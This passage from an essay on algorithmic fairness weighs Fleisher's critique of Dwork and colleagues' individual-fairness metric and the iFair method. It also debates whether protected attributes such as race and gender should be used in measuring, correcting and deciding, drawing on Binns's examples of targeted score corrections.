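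Dwork and colleagues wanted society to agree publicly on the distance, and the formula would then apply the agreed judgments to everyone. They never claimed to derive the distance from the formula. Fleisher concedes that individual fairness can collect these judgments and expose violations of them. His argument shows that individual fairness fails as a definition of fairness, but not that it is useless as a test.

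The objection is more damaging to iFair because its user makes only one visible moral judgment, when choosing which columns to mark as protected. Fitting then weights all other columns by how well they help preserve the data, and nobody has to defend those weights.

Fleisher also doubts that a suitable distance always exists. Suppose an admissions committee cannot decide between two applicants with the same grades and test scores, Bridget, who volunteers for charity, and Claire, who wins science competitions. Claire then retakes the SAT and gains 20 points, and the committee still cannot decide. If indecision means that the two are equally far from the ideal student, then Bridget is as far away as Claire was before and as Claire is now. But Claire has improved, so she must be closer than before, and no set of distances can meet all three conditions.

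The committee could answer that being unable to decide between two people is not the same as judging them equal. It could also rely on the Lipschitz condition staying safe when distances are too small. If it puts Bridget at distance zero from both versions of Claire, it has to give all of them the same chance, and the only loss is that 20 points on the SAT no longer count. That loss is small here, but a chain of such hard comparisons could erase large differences.

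### Whether to ignore protected attributes

iFair's target leaves protected attributes out, whereas Dwork and colleagues called their paper *Fairness Through Awareness* because their distance may use them. The case for leaving them out is partly that the rule is simple and blocks the first university's use of race. A distance that may take race into account can do so in either direction, and the Lipschitz condition accepts both.

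Adjustments for group membership also rest on averages. A wealthy applicant from the disadvantaged group who had a private tutor would get an extra 100 points, while a poor applicant outside the group would get none. There is also no obvious way to decide whether the adjustment should be 100 points or 50.

The same attribute can mean different things in different groups. Dwork and colleagues imagine one group whose most talented students go into engineering while the less talented go into finance, and another group where the reverse is true. An employer that looks for talent among finance graduates and ignores group membership will pick the wrong people from the first group, even if it picks the right number. Changing the weight given to a finance degree can't fix this, because the degree indicates less talent in the first group and more in the second.

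Ignoring protected attributes also rules out deliberate correction. Fleisher makes this objection to methods that require the same outcome when only a person's race or gender changes. Such methods classify the second university's policy as unfair, however good the university's reasons.

Much of the disagreement about using protected attributes disappears if measuring, correcting and deciding are considered separately. The case for using them in measuring is very strong, because comparing the acceptance rates of women and men requires knowing each person's gender. Lahoti and colleagues needed gender to find out how iFair affected the top ten. Correcting training data also requires the attribute, but only for the people in those data.

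Using group membership to decide about an applicant requires a better justification, and a more precise alternative often exists. Binns describes two applicants with the same exam score, one of whom took the exam in a second language and may therefore be more able. An employer can adjust for the language directly, without asking about ethnicity. Similarly, a college could correct SAT scores for the number of attempts. Both corrections help the people who had the disadvantage, but not others who merely belong to the same group. Both are compatible with iFair if someone corrects the scores before fitting the model.

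This only works if somebody recorded the cause. The bank in Binns's example may have no record of which borrowers its clerks treated leniently. Gender may then be the only information it has for correcting the repayment histories, and a method that ignores gender would repeat the clerks' favouritism in decisions about new applicants.
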